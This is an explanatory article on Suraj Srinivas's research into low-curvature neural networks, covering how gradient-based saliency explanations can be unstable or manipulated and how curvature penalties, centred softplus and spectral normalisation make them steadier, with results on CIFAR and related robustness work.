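# Suraj Srinivas on low-curvature neural networks and trustworthy gradient explanations

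## Gradient explanations and why Srinivas doubted them

Suraj Srinivas is a research scientist at Bosch Research in Sunnyvale, California, where he works on computer vision for autonomous driving. He received his doctorate in 2021 from EPFL in Lausanne and the Idiap Research Institute, under François Fleuret, and was a postdoctoral fellow at Harvard with Himabindu Lakkaraju from 2022 to 2024. In *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (2022), Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues aimed to train image classifiers with no more non-linearity than the task requires. They wanted steadier gradients and better resistance to tampered images, with less computation than the standard defence.

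A gradient explanation is a picture or set of scores, computed from a network's derivatives, that is meant to show which parts of an input mattered for the output. Two doubts about these explanations motivated that paper. One is that they change too much when the input barely changes. The other, which Srinivas raised in his doctoral work, is that they may describe something other than the classifier's decisions.

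### Gradients, saliency maps and adversarial examples

An image classifier takes in pixel values and computes one score, or logit, for each class. Write the logits for an image $x$ as $f_1(x), \dots, f_C(x)$. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(f_i(x))}{\sum_j \exp(f_j(x))}$$

Training lowers a loss, usually the cross-entropy $\ell_i = -\log p_i$, where $p_i$ is the probability the model assigns to the correct class $i$. The loss is near zero when $p_i$ is near one.

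The input gradient lists how fast an output changes as each pixel value changes. If raising one pixel by a tiny amount $t$ raises the score for "cat" by $3t$, the entry for that pixel is 3. The logit gradient uses a class score before the softmax as the output, and the loss gradient uses the training loss. A saliency map shows the size of each entry as brightness. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) defines the map using the class score, so the bright pixels are those where a small change would change that score most.

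A gradient describes a function only in the immediate surroundings of an image. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that a pixel can matter a great deal to a prediction and still have a gradient near zero, if the function is flat at that point. The Hessian, the matrix $H$ of second derivatives, measures how fast the gradient changes. For a small change $\delta$ to the image, the gradient changes by roughly $H\delta$. A linear function has a Hessian of zero, so its gradient is the same everywhere.

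An adversarial example is an image that someone has changed slightly so that the network misclassifies it. The usual defence is adversarial training, in which an attack produces new adversarial examples at each training step and the network learns to classify them correctly. This is slow because each attack takes several extra passes through the network. Gradient-norm regularisation is a related method that needs less computation. It adds a penalty on the size of the input gradient to the training loss, so that small changes to the pixels have less effect on the output.

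### Stable, faithful, perceptually aligned

People praise gradients for three properties. A gradient is stable if it barely changes between nearby images. It is faithful if it shows what the model relies on. It is perceptually aligned if it looks meaningful to a person, for instance by tracing the outline of an animal in a photograph.

None of these properties implies another. A linear classifier's gradient is perfectly stable and consists of the classifier's own weights, yet it may look like static. A simple edge drawing of the photograph would look meaningful and survive a little noise, but it would contain no information about the network. The properties can still occur together in practice. For example, adversarial training tends to produce sparse and perceptually aligned saliency maps, as *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) notes, although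 the training objective does not include interpretability.

### Nearly identical images, different explanations

In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (2017, published at AAAI in 2019), Ghorbani, Abid and Zou looked for pairs of images that a person cannot tell apart and that a network labels the same, but whose explanations differ greatly. They took 512 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, that a pre-trained network had classified correctly. Their attack works like an ordinary adversarial attack, but it aims to change the saliency map instead of the label. Over 300 steps, it adjusts the pixels in the direction that most changes the map, keeps the total change within a small limit, and accepts only results with the original label. In one case, the network still correctly labelled a picture as a trailer truck, but the saliency moved to a cloud above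 the truck.

Random noise was enough to disturb the maps. When Ghorbani and colleagues randomly shifted each pixel value up or down by 8 (values usually run from 0 to 255), on average fewer than 30% of the 1,000 most salient pixels remained in the top 1,000. The damage was less visible than that figure suggests, because the noise left the overall shape of the maps largely unchanged. They needed a deliberate attack to move the bright region somewhere else.

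Their analysis starts from the approximation $H\delta$ and a toy model, a weighted sum of pixels $w \cdot x$ passed through one non-linear function. If every pixel moves a little in the direction of its weight's sign, the relative change in the gradient grows with the sum of the absolute weights. For a weight vector of length one, spread evenly over $d$ pixels, that sum is $\sqrt{d}$. Many invisible changes add up, which fits the finding that the smaller CIFAR-10 images were harder to attack. The toy model cannot explain why the bright region moves, because its gradient always points along $w$ and only changes in length, so a normalised map would not change. For the region to move, the network has to combine many such units with different weights.

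Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, chose the false explanation in advance. They used gradient descent to adjust an image so that its explanation came close to a target map while the network's output stayed nearly constant. A picture of a dog could be given the explanation for a picture of a cat. They tested this on 100 random images for each of six explanation methods. No classification changed, and the median change in the output was around a thousandth.

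They traced the problem to curvature. The images that give the same output form a surface in the space of possible images, and the gradient is perpendicular to that surface. If the gradient's direction changes a lot over a short step along the surface, the surface must bend sharply there. Their theorem bounds the change in the gradient's direction by the largest curvature of the surface times the distance travelled along it. The proof derives a bound on the curvature from a bound on the Hessian, provided the gradient does not shrink towards zero.

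The 2022 paper cites this work as showing that gradient instability is primarily due to large Hessian norms. This slightly overstates the result, because the theorem gives only an upper bound. Under its conditions, a small Hessian guarantees a steady gradient direction, but the direction can also be steady when the Hessian is large. Reducing the Hessian is still useful in practice, and a follow-up by the same group, *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020), found steadier explanations in networks trained with a penalty on the Hessian.

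Ghorbani and colleagues stressed that the saliency map *correctly* captures the network's sensitivity at both the original image and the altered one. The maps differ because the sensitivity itself differs, so in this limited sense the explanations are faithful, though unstable.

### The same classifier, different gradients

In *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, presented at ICLR 2021, Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) kept the image fixed and changed the network. They added the same function of the input, $g(x)$, to every logit. This multiplies every exponential in the softmax's numerator and denominator by $\exp(g(x))$, so the factor cancels. The probabilities and the loss stay exactly the same for every image, whatever function $g$ is.

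The loss gradient also survives. It is

$$\nabla \ell_i = -\nabla f_i + \sum_j p_j \nabla f_j$$

The first term gains $-\nabla g$. The second gains $+\nabla g$ because the probabilities sum to one, so the two additions cancel. The logit gradient has no second term to cancel the addition, so it becomes $\nabla f_i + \nabla g$, where $g$ is arbitrary.

For example, suppose a classifier for two-pixel images has a logit of $2x_1$ for class A and $x_2$ for class B, and both pixels of the input equal 1. Here are the original classifier and two altered versions, with the loss gradient taken for A as the correct class.

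| Added to both logits | Logits (A, B) | Probability of A | Logit gradient of A | Loss gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 2, 1 | 0.73 | (2, 0) | (−0.54, 0.27) |
| $10x_2$ | 12, 11 | 0.73 | (2, 10) | (−0.54, 0.27) |
| $-2x_1$ | 0, −1 | 0.73 | (0, 0) | (−0.54, 0.27) |

The three classifiers agree on every image, but a saliency map of A's logit would mark only the first pixel for the original, mostly the second pixel for the next version, and nothing for the last. Even the original's map is incomplete, since it omits the second pixel, which counts against A. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) makes the general point that one logit's gradient misses part of an input's effect on the loss, and that capturing all of it requires the gradients of every logit.

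Cross-entropy depends on the logits only through the probabilities, so it does not determine the part that all the logits share. That part comes from the starting weights, the architecture and any other penalties, even when nobody deliberately adds a term like $10x_2$. Such a term is also easy to add to a real network. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) describes adding ten times the summed activations at one corner of the last pooling layer to every logit. This leaves the predictions unchanged but raises the gradient of every logit with respect to those corner units by ten.

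Srinivas and Fleuret proved that a classifier's behaviour does not determine its logit gradients, and concluded that individual logit gradients are "meaningless on their own". The 2022 paper's claim that they are independent of model behaviour is too strong, because the proof leaves open whether the logit gradients of an ordinary trained network are informative. Srinivas and Fleuret were puzzled that these gradients usually look so sensible.

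### A density model inside the classifier

Their answer is that the logits can double as a model of what images look like. A classifier is meant to give $p(y \mid x)$, the probability of a label given an image. One can also define a joint probability of image and label as $\exp(f_i(x))/Z$, where $Z$ is a constant that makes everything sum to one. Applying Bayes' rule to this definition gives back the ordinary softmax, so it is consistent with the classifier. If all classes are equally common, it follows that

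$$\nabla_x \log p(x \mid y=i) = \nabla_x f_i(x)$$

The constant drops out because it does not depend on $x$. On this reading, the logit gradient points towards images that are more typical of class $i$, according to a density model that nobody intended to train. The arbitrary function $g$ is consistent with this reading, because adding it changes how likely each image is for all classes alike and does not change the odds between labels.

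Srinivas and Fleuret then guessed that logit gradients look structured because this implicit density model resembles the real distribution of images. To test this, they trained 18-layer networks in which the resemblance should be better or worse, using CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. To improve the resemblance, they added a score-matching penalty, which fits the gradient of the log density and so avoids computing $Z$. The penalty pushes the network towards small gradients at the training images and a low sum of the Hessian's diagonal entries, which makes real images sit near peaks of the density. To worsen the resemblance, they used "anti-score-matching", which pushes that sum up. A fourth network had plain gradient-norm regularisation.

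To see what each density model had learned, they started from random inputs and used gradient ascent to increase the logit of a chosen class. A separately trained classifier then labelled the resulting images. The GAN-test score is the share of images it assigned to the chosen class.

| Network | GAN-test score | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 59.5% | 78.0% |
| Anti-score-matching | 16.4% | 74.9% |
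| Score-matching | 72.8% | 72.2% |
| Gradient-norm regularisation | 80.1% | 76.6% |

The hypothesis predicts the collapse under anti-score-matching, but the top score fits it less well, because it went to a network that was not trained to model density. Srinivas and Fleuret called this surprising and did not explain it. Score-matching also includes a gradient-norm penalty, so the experiment cannot cleanly separate the benefit of a better density model from that of smaller gradients. The order of the top two is also uncertain. In a sweep over settings, one score-matched network reached 85.6% on the GAN-test with 75.4% accuracy, while another scored 40.7%, well below the baseline.

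The GAN-test concerns generated images, so the authors also tested the explanations directly. They replaced the pixels that a gradient ranked least important with the image's mean value and measured how accurate the classifier remained. Gradients from the score-matched and gradient-norm-regularised networks did best, and those from the anti-score-matched network did worst. Because a network might do well only by tolerating damaged images, they repeated the test, using each of the four networks' gradients to choose the pixels but always measuring the accuracy of the same baseline classifier. The gradients of the two regularised networks again did best, identifying the pixels the baseline didn't need better than its own gradients did.

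That last result makes more sense if good gradients contain information about images, such as where the object is and where the background begins, than if they describe only the network they come from. Such information would help predict how almost any competent classifier behaves. To that extent the evidence supports the density reading, and it also shows that a high score on a deletion test is weak evidence of faithfulness.

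Srinivas and Fleuret advised practitioners to avoid tools based on logit gradients. If that was impossible, they recommended using them only on gradient-norm-regularised or score-matched networks, whose gradients at least estimate the data distribution more reliably. Logit gradients are still the more common choice, according to *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026). One reason besides habit is that the loss gradient shrinks towards zero when a network is confident, which is why *GAUGE* (2026) prefers the logit. Srinivas and Fleuret had noticed this weakness too, and warned that noise left over from training could outweigh such small values. Another option is to explain the difference between two classes' scores, in which $g$ cancels. *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy* (2026) does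 this for a related family of heat maps.

In the 2022 paper, Srinivas and colleagues used the loss gradient, citing the 2021 result as their reason. This choice removes the problem of the arbitrary $g$. Low curvature could not have removed it, since $g$ can be linear, like the $10x_2$ in the example, and so have no curvature but still send the logit gradient in the wrong direction. The abstract of a 2023 MERL seminar talk, *Pitfalls and Opportunities in Interpretable Machine Learning*, blurs this distinction by presenting low-curvature training as the way to resolve explanations' reliance on $p(x \mid y)$. Loss gradients can still be unstable, however. Srinivas and Fleuret had shown that a tiny, rapid ripple in the loss is enough to distort them, and the low-curvature method addressed this remaining problem.

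## Curvature and how low-curvature networks are trained

A large Hessian can mean that a function bends sharply, or only that it is steep. Multiplying a function by ten makes its Hessian ten times larger, although the function is exactly as linear as before. Srinivas and colleagues wanted to measure non-linearity alone, so they divided the size of the Hessian by the size of the gradient:

$$C_f(x) = \frac{\|\nabla^2 f(x)\|_2}{\|\nabla f(x)\|_2 + \varepsilon}$$

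The numerator is the spectral norm of the Hessian, the most the matrix can stretch a vector of length one. The small constant $\varepsilon$ avoids division by zero. They called this ratio normalised curvature, or just curvature. Scaling the function leaves its curvature almost unchanged, and a linear function has zero curvature. As a rule of thumb, a short step of length $r$ changes the gradient by at most about $rC_f$ times the gradient's length. At a curvature of 100, a step of 0.001 can change the gradient by up to about 10%.

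Without dividing by the gradient norm, a network with small gradients would look more linear than it is. The 2022 experiments on CIFAR-100 included one network trained with an older curvature penalty called CURE and a low-curvature neural network (LCNN) trained with the new method. Their average Hessian norms are similar, at 979 for CURE and 1,144 for the LCNN, but their average gradient norms are 8.9 and 22.0. The average curvature is 116 for CURE and 69.5 for the LCNN, so the LCNN is more linear by the new measure.

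### Two earlier methods

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, noticed that fine-tuning a network on adversarial examples makes its loss much less curved around each image. To find out whether low curvature was the cause of the robustness or a by-product, they built CURE, which lowers curvature without using adversarial examples. It adds this penalty to the loss:

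$$\|\nabla \ell(x + hz) - \nabla \ell(x)\|^2$$

Here $h$ is a step size and $z$ is a unit vector with the signs of the loss gradient. The penalty compares the gradient at an image with the gradient a short step away, without computing the Hessian. One direction per image is enough because the gradient tends to point in the direction where the loss curves most. The average cosine between the gradient and the direction of greatest curvature was 0.43 for an ordinary network and 0.90 after adversarial fine-tuning, compared with about 0.02 for two random directions. CURE still needs extra backward passes, and it controls curvature only near the training images.

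*Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* tested a penalty on the Hessian too, but also two cheaper measures that work through the network's components. Most networks use the ReLU activation, $\max(0, x)$, which has a kink at zero. Softplus is a rounded version:

$$s(x;\beta) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log(1 + e^{\beta x})$$

A smaller $\beta$ makes a gentler bend. For fully connected networks, the paper proves a bound on the Hessian that grows with $\beta$ and with the size of the weights. A modest $\beta$ therefore helps, and so does weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every training step. On CIFAR-10, a $\beta$ of 5 or 10 barely reduced accuracy, while smaller values reduced it more. This method adds almost no training time, but it requires choosing $\beta$ in advance.

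### A bound built from the layers

Srinivas and colleagues wanted to penalise curvature everywhere, with a single backward pass per training step. They did this by bounding the whole network's curvature in terms of properties of its layers.

The idea is easiest to see in one dimension. Let $f$ be a chain of layers $f_1, \dots, f_L$, each of which takes one number and returns one number. By the chain rule, $f'$ is the product of the layers' slopes, so $\log|f'|$ is the sum of the logarithms of those slopes. Differentiating $\log|f'|$ gives $f''/f'$, which is the curvature apart from its sign. Differentiating the sum gives one term per layer, multiplied by the rate at which that layer's input moves when $x$ moves:

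$$\frac{f''}{f'} = \sum_{i=1}^{L} \frac{f_i''}{f_i'} \prod_{j=1}^{i-1} f_j' \qquad\text{and so}\qquad C_f \le \sum_{i=1}^{L} C_{f_i} \prod_{j=1}^{i-1} |f_j'|$$

A layer adds more to the network's curvature if the layers before it are steep. The slopes of later layers don't affect this contribution, because they scale $f'$ and $f''$ equally. Suppose a network consists of a softplus with curvature at most 2, a linear layer that multiplies by 5, and another softplus with curvature at most 2. Its curvature is at most $2 + 5 \times 2 = 12$.

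The lemma as printed runs the product to $i$ instead of $i-1$, which wrongly includes the layer's own slope. In a one-layer network, for example, a softplus at zero has slope 1/2 and curvature $\beta/2$, which exceeds the printed bound of $\beta/4$. In Srinivas and colleagues' appendix, the product correctly stops at $i-1$ until the last steps of the proof. The error does not affect the method, because the extra factor is the largest slope of a softplus, which is 1.

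The theorem for real networks has the same form. A network's curvature is at most a sum over layers, where each layer's curvature is multiplied by its width and by the Lipschitz constants of the layers before it. A Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which a function can stretch the distance between two inputs, so it takes the place of the slope. The width appears because the second derivative of a layer with many outputs is a three-dimensional array, whose norm is hard to compute. Srinivas and colleagues flatten the array into a matrix, whose norm is at least as large, and bound that norm instead. A convolutional layer with 64 channels on a 32 × 32 image has 65,536 outputs, so the bound can be far above the true curvature. They considered the width factor unimportant because they only wanted something to minimise.

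### The components of an LCNN

The bound leaves two things to control, the curvature of the activations and the Lipschitz constants of the linear layers.

For the activations, softplus is a natural choice, since its curvature is $\beta(1 - s')$ and so never exceeds $\beta$. However, its output at zero is $\log 2/\beta$, which grows without limit as $\beta$ shrinks, and stacking layers makes this worse. Applying softplus $n$ times to an input of zero gives $\log(n+1)/\beta$. With $\beta = 0.1$, seventeen applications turn 0 into about 29. The centred softplus subtracts the offset:

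$$s_0(x;\beta) = s(x;\beta) - \frac{\log 2}{\beta}$$

Now zero stays at zero through any number of layers. As $\beta$ falls towards zero the function approaches the straight line $x/2$, and as $\beta$ grows it approaches ReLU. Each activation layer learns its own $\beta$, so training can make some layers nearly linear and leave others sharply bent.

For fully connected layers, the method uses spectral normalisation, which divides the weight matrix by its largest stretching factor so that the Lipschitz constant is exactly 1. It normalises convolutions in an equivalent way.

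Batch normalisation is harder to constrain. After training, it divides each channel by a stored standard deviation, so a channel that varied little during training gets a large multiplier. Forcing the largest multiplier down to 1 made training diverge or fail to start, so Srinivas and colleagues capped it at a value $\gamma$ that each layer learns separately.

The training loss then includes a penalty on both sets of learned values:

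$$\lambda_\beta \sum_i \beta_i + \lambda_\gamma \sum_j \log \gamma_j$$

This penalty is based on the theorem and encourages low curvature, but it doesn't guarantee it. The theorem's bound multiplies the $\gamma$ values together and then by the $\beta$ values, which would grow extremely large in a deep network. The penalty adds the terms instead, so it ignores the order of the layers. For example, a softplus with $\beta = 2$ followed by a multiplication by 10 has curvature at most 2, but if the multiplication comes first, the limit is 20. The penalty is the same in both cases. ResNet-18, the 18-layer network in the main experiments, also has shortcuts that add a block's input to its output. Even if everything inside a block has a Lipschitz constant of 1, the whole block's constant can reach 2.

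### Results on CIFAR-100

Srinivas and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks for 200 epochs (passes through the training data) and averaged the results over two runs. The "standard" network used softplus with $\beta = 1000$, which is nearly ReLU but has a usable second derivative. Norms and curvatures are averages over test images, and the times are for a GTX 1080 Ti graphics card.

| Network | Gradient norm | Hessian norm | Curvature | Accuracy | Seconds per epoch |
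|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19.7 | 6,062 | 270.9 | 77.4% | about 100 |
| Softplus with weight decay | 18.1 | 1,053 | 70.4 | 77.4% | about 100 |
| LCNN | 22.0 | 1,144 | 69.5 | 77.3% | about 160 |
| Gradient-norm regularisation | 8.9 | 777 | 89.5 | 77.2% | about 270 |
| LCNN with gradient-norm regularisation | 9.9 | 154 | 25.3 | 77.3% | about 350 |
| CURE | 8.9 | 979 | 116.3 | 76.5% | about 500 |
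| Adversarial training | 8.0 | 501 | 63.8 | 77.0% | about 500 |

The LCNN has about a quarter of the standard network's curvature. The older softplus method achieves about the same reduction without adding training time, whereas the LCNN adds about 60%. Adversarial training reduces curvature slightly more than either, though it doesn't target curvature. Combining an LCNN with gradient-norm regularisation reduces curvature much further, to less than a tenth of the standard network's.

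The accuracies are nearly equal partly because Srinivas and colleagues chose the strongest penalties that did not hurt accuracy. The results still show that a network can lose most of its curvature without losing accuracy on this task.

The efficiency gain is moderate, since the combination takes about 70% as long as adversarial training. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had used CURE for only 20 epochs, on networks that were already trained. At the speeds in the table, 200 standard epochs followed by 20 of CURE would take about 8 hours, compared with 19 for the combination. The 2022 comparison did not include such a short CURE run, so it's unclear how much curvature one would remove.

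Why does gradient-norm regularisation lower curvature at all, when the measure was designed to ignore the size of the gradient? The answer probably lies in the loss, whose Hessian has two parts:

$$\nabla^2 \ell = J^\top\left(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top\right)J + \sum_c (p_c - y_c)\,\nabla^2 f_c$$

$J$ holds the gradients of all the logits, $p$ the predicted probabilities, and $y_c$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The LCNN penalties reduce the second part, which contains the logits' Hessians. The first part grows with the square of the logit gradients, so a penalty on gradients can shrink this part faster than it shrinks the gradient of the loss. Srinivas and colleagues suggested this as a partial explanation, and it is consistent with the success of combining the two kinds of penalty.

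The formula also contradicts a statement in the appendix by Srinivas and colleagues that the loss always has lower curvature than the logits. A linear classifier's logits have no curvature, but its loss is curved. For example, with one input, two classes and a difference of $wx$ between the logits, the curvature of the loss is $|w|p$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct class.

### Which components matter

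Srinivas and colleagues also trained networks with only one of the three components. Centred softplus alone gave a curvature of 57.5 and capped batch normalisation alone gave 65.8, both slightly lower than the full LCNN's 69.4. Spectral normalisation alone gave 359, higher than the standard network's 271, though the standard figure varied by about 75 between runs. The researchers presumed that batch normalisation made up for the flexibility that spectral normalisation removed.

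This weakens the case for the full design, because spectral normalisation accounts for most of the extra computation. The argument for keeping it is that the bound includes every layer, so a network constrained in only some layers could compensate in the others, and a shortcut that works for ResNet-18 may fail elsewhere. Srinivas and colleagues nevertheless offer a minimal recipe for images on their code page: centred softplus, large weight decay on $\beta$, and gradient-norm regularisation. They warn that their theory does not support it.

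Further tests used VGG-11, an older network without shortcuts, and SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. Curvature fell again, but by less. For VGG-11 on CIFAR-100, it fell from 86 to 41 with an LCNN, 27 with adversarial training, and 24 with the combination. On SVHN, the LCNN reduced curvature from 54 to 30 for VGG-11 and from 78 to 25 for ResNet-18. In all three cases, adversarial training produced lower curvature than the LCNN alone, and the combination produced the lowest. These tests did not include the older softplus method.

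These images are all small, and the networks contain no self-attention, the central component of transformers. Srinivas and colleagues also did not settle how low curvature affects learning from few examples or from wrong labels.

### Training images and test images

Unexpectedly, curvature in the standard network differed by only 2.5% between training and test images, while gradient and Hessian norms were both nearly 13 times larger on test images. (These figures assume the reported differences are fractions of the training value, because the printed formula divides by the test value and could not give a result above one when the test value is larger.) For the LCNN, curvature differed by 13%, still far less than the two norms did. Srinivas and colleagues took these results as a sign that curvature may be a stable property of a model, and left the explanation to future work.

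The two-class example suggests a simple reason. The gradient of the loss has size $|w|(1-p)$ and the second derivative is $w^2p(1-p)$. Both shrink as the network becomes more certain of the right answer, but the factor $1-p$ cancels in their ratio. A network that is 99.9% sure has a gradient ten times smaller than one that is 99% sure, but almost the same curvature by this measure. Networks are usually more certain about images they trained on. If this is the reason, the measure is stable largely because of how it is defined.

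### Methods with a guarantee

*Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* (Singla and Feizi, 2020) uses a curvature bound to guarantee robustness. It combines the sizes of the weights with limits on the activations' derivatives to derive a bound on the Hessian that holds for every input. This bound limits how quickly the scores can change, which gives a distance within which no alteration of the image can change the predicted class. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the network classifies correctly with a guaranteed distance above some threshold.

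Singla and Feizi tested fully connected networks with two to four layers on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. An ordinary three-layer network had 98.4% accuracy, but its curvature bound was so large that its certified accuracy at a distance of 0.5 was zero. Adding the bound to the training loss raised certified accuracy to 88.3% and lowered ordinary accuracy to 97.7%. The penalty and the guarantee are the same quantity here, so training improves the guarantee directly. But the bound multiplies the norms of successive layers, and they expected it to be loose for very deep networks.

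Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab (2024), in *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, extended the approach to convolutions and to layers with shortcuts. They bound the Lipschitz constant of the network's first derivative, written $L_{Df}$ for a function $f$. For a layer $g$ followed by a layer $f$, using ordinary distances, the rule is

$$L_{D(f \circ g)} \le L_f\,L_{Dg} + L_{Df}\,L_g^2$$

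Applying the rule repeatedly gives a bound for the whole network that needs no three-dimensional arrays and has no explicit width factor. If every layer has a Lipschitz constant of 1, the bound reduces to a sum of the layers' constants, which justifies adding up the layers as the LCNN penalty does.

Training for these guarantees can reduce accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a convolutional network with ordinary training had 80.0% accuracy and no certified accuracy. With the curvature penalty and a modified loss, the same architecture had 61.2% accuracy, and 49.5% certified accuracy at a distance of 36/255 (about 0.14). A fully connected network lost no accuracy, but it had only 61.9% with ordinary training. Entesari and colleagues could also prove for some images that an adversarial example must exist nearby. For one network with 56.2% accuracy, the two kinds of proof together showed that between 47.2%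 and 49.7% of images were robustly classified. They describe the LCNN work as improving robustness empirically, which is fair because LCNNs offer no proof, though they keep their accuracy on a harder task.

### Transformers

The layer-by-layer bound does not carry over directly to transformers. In self-attention, each part of the input takes a weighted average of the other parts, with weights that depend on the input. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) explains that the Lipschitz constant of this operation grows without limit as the inputs grow, so any bound has to assume inputs of limited size. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) calls constraining the constant "an open research problem". *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (2025) offers a tighter local bound and a penalty based on it, but these limit the slope of attention rather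 than its curvature.

*Curvature Tuning* (Hu and Balestriero, 2025) is a more direct attempt that changes only the activations. It replaces the ReLUs of a trained network with a smoother function and adjusts one number, without further training. This causes the same drift that centred softplus is meant to prevent, so Hu and Balestriero average softplus with another smooth activation that shifts outputs the opposite way. In ReLU versions of Swin, an image transformer, this improved accuracy on nine other datasets by a relative 2.4% for the smaller model and 3.3% for the larger. The theory only partly covers these models, because attention is non-linear regardless of the activations. The gains may also be somewhat inflated, because they picked the best setting using the test set.

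*Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* instead raises the learning rate. Large steps tend to move training towards regions where the loss is flat with respect to the weights. The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, the network then also has lower curvature with respect to its inputs. The experiments used ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, trained on Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet, and measured how much an attacker could change the direction of a gradient explanation. On a scale from 0 to 2, the average change fell from 0.61 to 0.10 for ResNet-50 but only from 0.11 to 0.07 for the transformer, which had less room to improve. A penalty on the input gradient gave similar values and slightly higher accuracy, but required about four times as much computation.

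The benefit often did not extend to explanations made from the attention weights. A higher learning rate lets attention concentrate on fewer parts of the image, and the paper argues that this gives an attacker more room to shift it. Removing the step that makes the attention weights sum to one restored the benefit with some activation functions, but such a model cannot reuse existing pretrained weights. The paper does not include LCNNs in the comparison and leaves larger datasets and pretrained transformers to future work.

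## What low curvature does for gradient stability and adversarial robustness

Srinivas and colleagues proved curvature-based bounds on how much the gradient and the loss can change, and tested the networks described above for gradient stability and adversarial robustness. The evidence for more stable gradients is good. The robustness came mostly from the penalty on gradient size, and low curvature added a little.

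### How far a gradient can move

Let $d$ be the largest curvature near an image and $r$ the length of the change $\epsilon$ made to the image. Proposition 1 limits the relative change in the gradient:

$$\frac{\|\nabla f(x+\epsilon)-\nabla f(x)\|}{\|\nabla f(x)\|} \le r d\, e^{rd}$$

In the proof, curvature limits how fast the logarithm of the gradient's length can change, so over a distance $r$ the gradient can grow by a factor of at most $e^{rd}$. The change in the gradient is at most $r$ times the norm of the Hessian, which is at most $d$ times the length of the gradient at that point. Multiplying these limits gives a bound of $rd\,e^{rd}$ on the change relative to the starting gradient's length. If the function is nearly quadratic over the step, the exponential factor drops out and leaves the rule of thumb $rd$.

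By this rule, at $r = 0.01$, the gradient of the standard CIFAR-100 network (curvature 271) can change by up to 2.7 times its own length, which is enough to point it in any direction. For the LCNN with gradient-norm regularisation (curvature 25.3), the limit is 0.25 times its length, so the gradient can turn by only about 15 degrees. These figures are only illustrative, because the theorem uses the maximum curvature and Srinivas and colleagues measured averages.

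They tested the prediction by adding random noise of length 0.001 to 0.1 to CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images. The low-curvature networks' gradients changed about a tenth as much as the standard network's, and the change grew with the noise roughly as $rd$ predicts.

Random noise is a mild test, though. The research that motivated the work searched for the most damaging changes instead. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that the loss curves strongly in only a few directions. A random step across the 3,072 values of a CIFAR image mostly misses those directions, but an attacker can aim for them.

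*Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* has better evidence on deliberate manipulation, although not for LCNNs. Training a ResNet-50 with softplus from the start cut the average change that attacks caused from 0.61 to 0.10, and adversarial training cut it to 0.21. Replacing ReLU with softplus after training cut it to 0.00, but accuracy fell to 10%, which is chance level for ten classes, so a gradient can be stable because the network no longer does anything useful.

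### Steady outputs with unsteady gradients

Srinivas and Fleuret used a low, rapid sine wave to distort loss gradients. For example, adding $0.001\sin(1000x)$ to a loss with one input changes the loss by at most 0.001, but changes its slope by up to 1 and its second derivative by up to 1,000. If the slope was 0.5 before, it now swings between −0.5 and 1.5 over a distance of about 0.003, so even the sign of the explanation is unreliable.

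Such a ripple does not show up in accuracy, and little in ordinary training would remove it. A limit on curvature rules it out. If the second derivative must stay below 25, a ripple of the same height must oscillate much more slowly, and it can change the slope by only about 0.16. Two low-curvature networks whose losses nearly agree must therefore also have similar gradients.

### Explanations that survive retraining

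That matters when an organisation retrains a model on new data. In *On Minimizing the Impact of Dataset Shifts on Actionable Explanations* (2023), Meyer, Ley and colleagues, including Srinivas and Lakkaraju, give the example of a loan applicant who is told that a low salary was the main reason for rejection. The applicant then raises their salary, but the lender has meanwhile updated the model, and credit score now matters most.

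Meyer and colleagues' theory links the change in the gradient to how much the data changed, how strong the weight decay was, and how sharply the activations bend. For a network with one hidden layer, the bound on this change includes a term proportional to the largest curvature of the activation. They note that these conditions are sufficient for stable explanations but not necessary.

They tested small networks on tabular data. In one experiment, they trained on World Health Organization life-expectancy data from before 2012, then retrained from scratch on the full dataset. The average distance between the old and new gradients was 0.150 with ReLU, 0.102 with softplus at $\beta = 10$ and 0.076 at $\beta = 5$, although the ranges overlapped. Raising weight decay from 0.001 to 0.01 in the ReLU network had a larger effect, cutting the distance from 0.150 to 0.003. Part of that drop may only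 mean that the gradients were smaller. But on loan data, low curvature and weight decay also improved how well the old and new networks agreed on the five most important features, which does not depend on the gradients' size.

The choice of explanation method mattered even more. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over many noisy copies of an input. On the loan data, with ordinary ReLU networks, Meyer and colleagues found that the old and new models had the same top five features with the same signs for only 1% of test cases using plain gradients, but 90% using SmoothGrad. SmoothGrad can therefore make explanations much steadier without any change to how the network is trained, though these explanations describe the network's average behaviour around the input.

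Explanations that are more stable under changes to the input can be less stable under retraining. Meyer and colleagues found that a higher learning rate made explanations change more after retraining, whereas in the ResNet-50 experiments it made them harder to manipulate by altering the image.

### Is low curvature necessary for robustness?

Proposition 2 limits how much the loss can change:

$$|f(x+\epsilon)-f(x)| \le r\,\|\nabla f(x)\|\left(1+\tfrac{1}{2}\,rd\,e^{rd}\right)$$

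This version is from the appendix. The main text omits the factor of ½, which makes the limit looser but still valid. The 1 in the brackets accounts for the change that the slope alone could cause. The other term is the most that curvature can add, and for small steps its contribution grows with the square of the distance.

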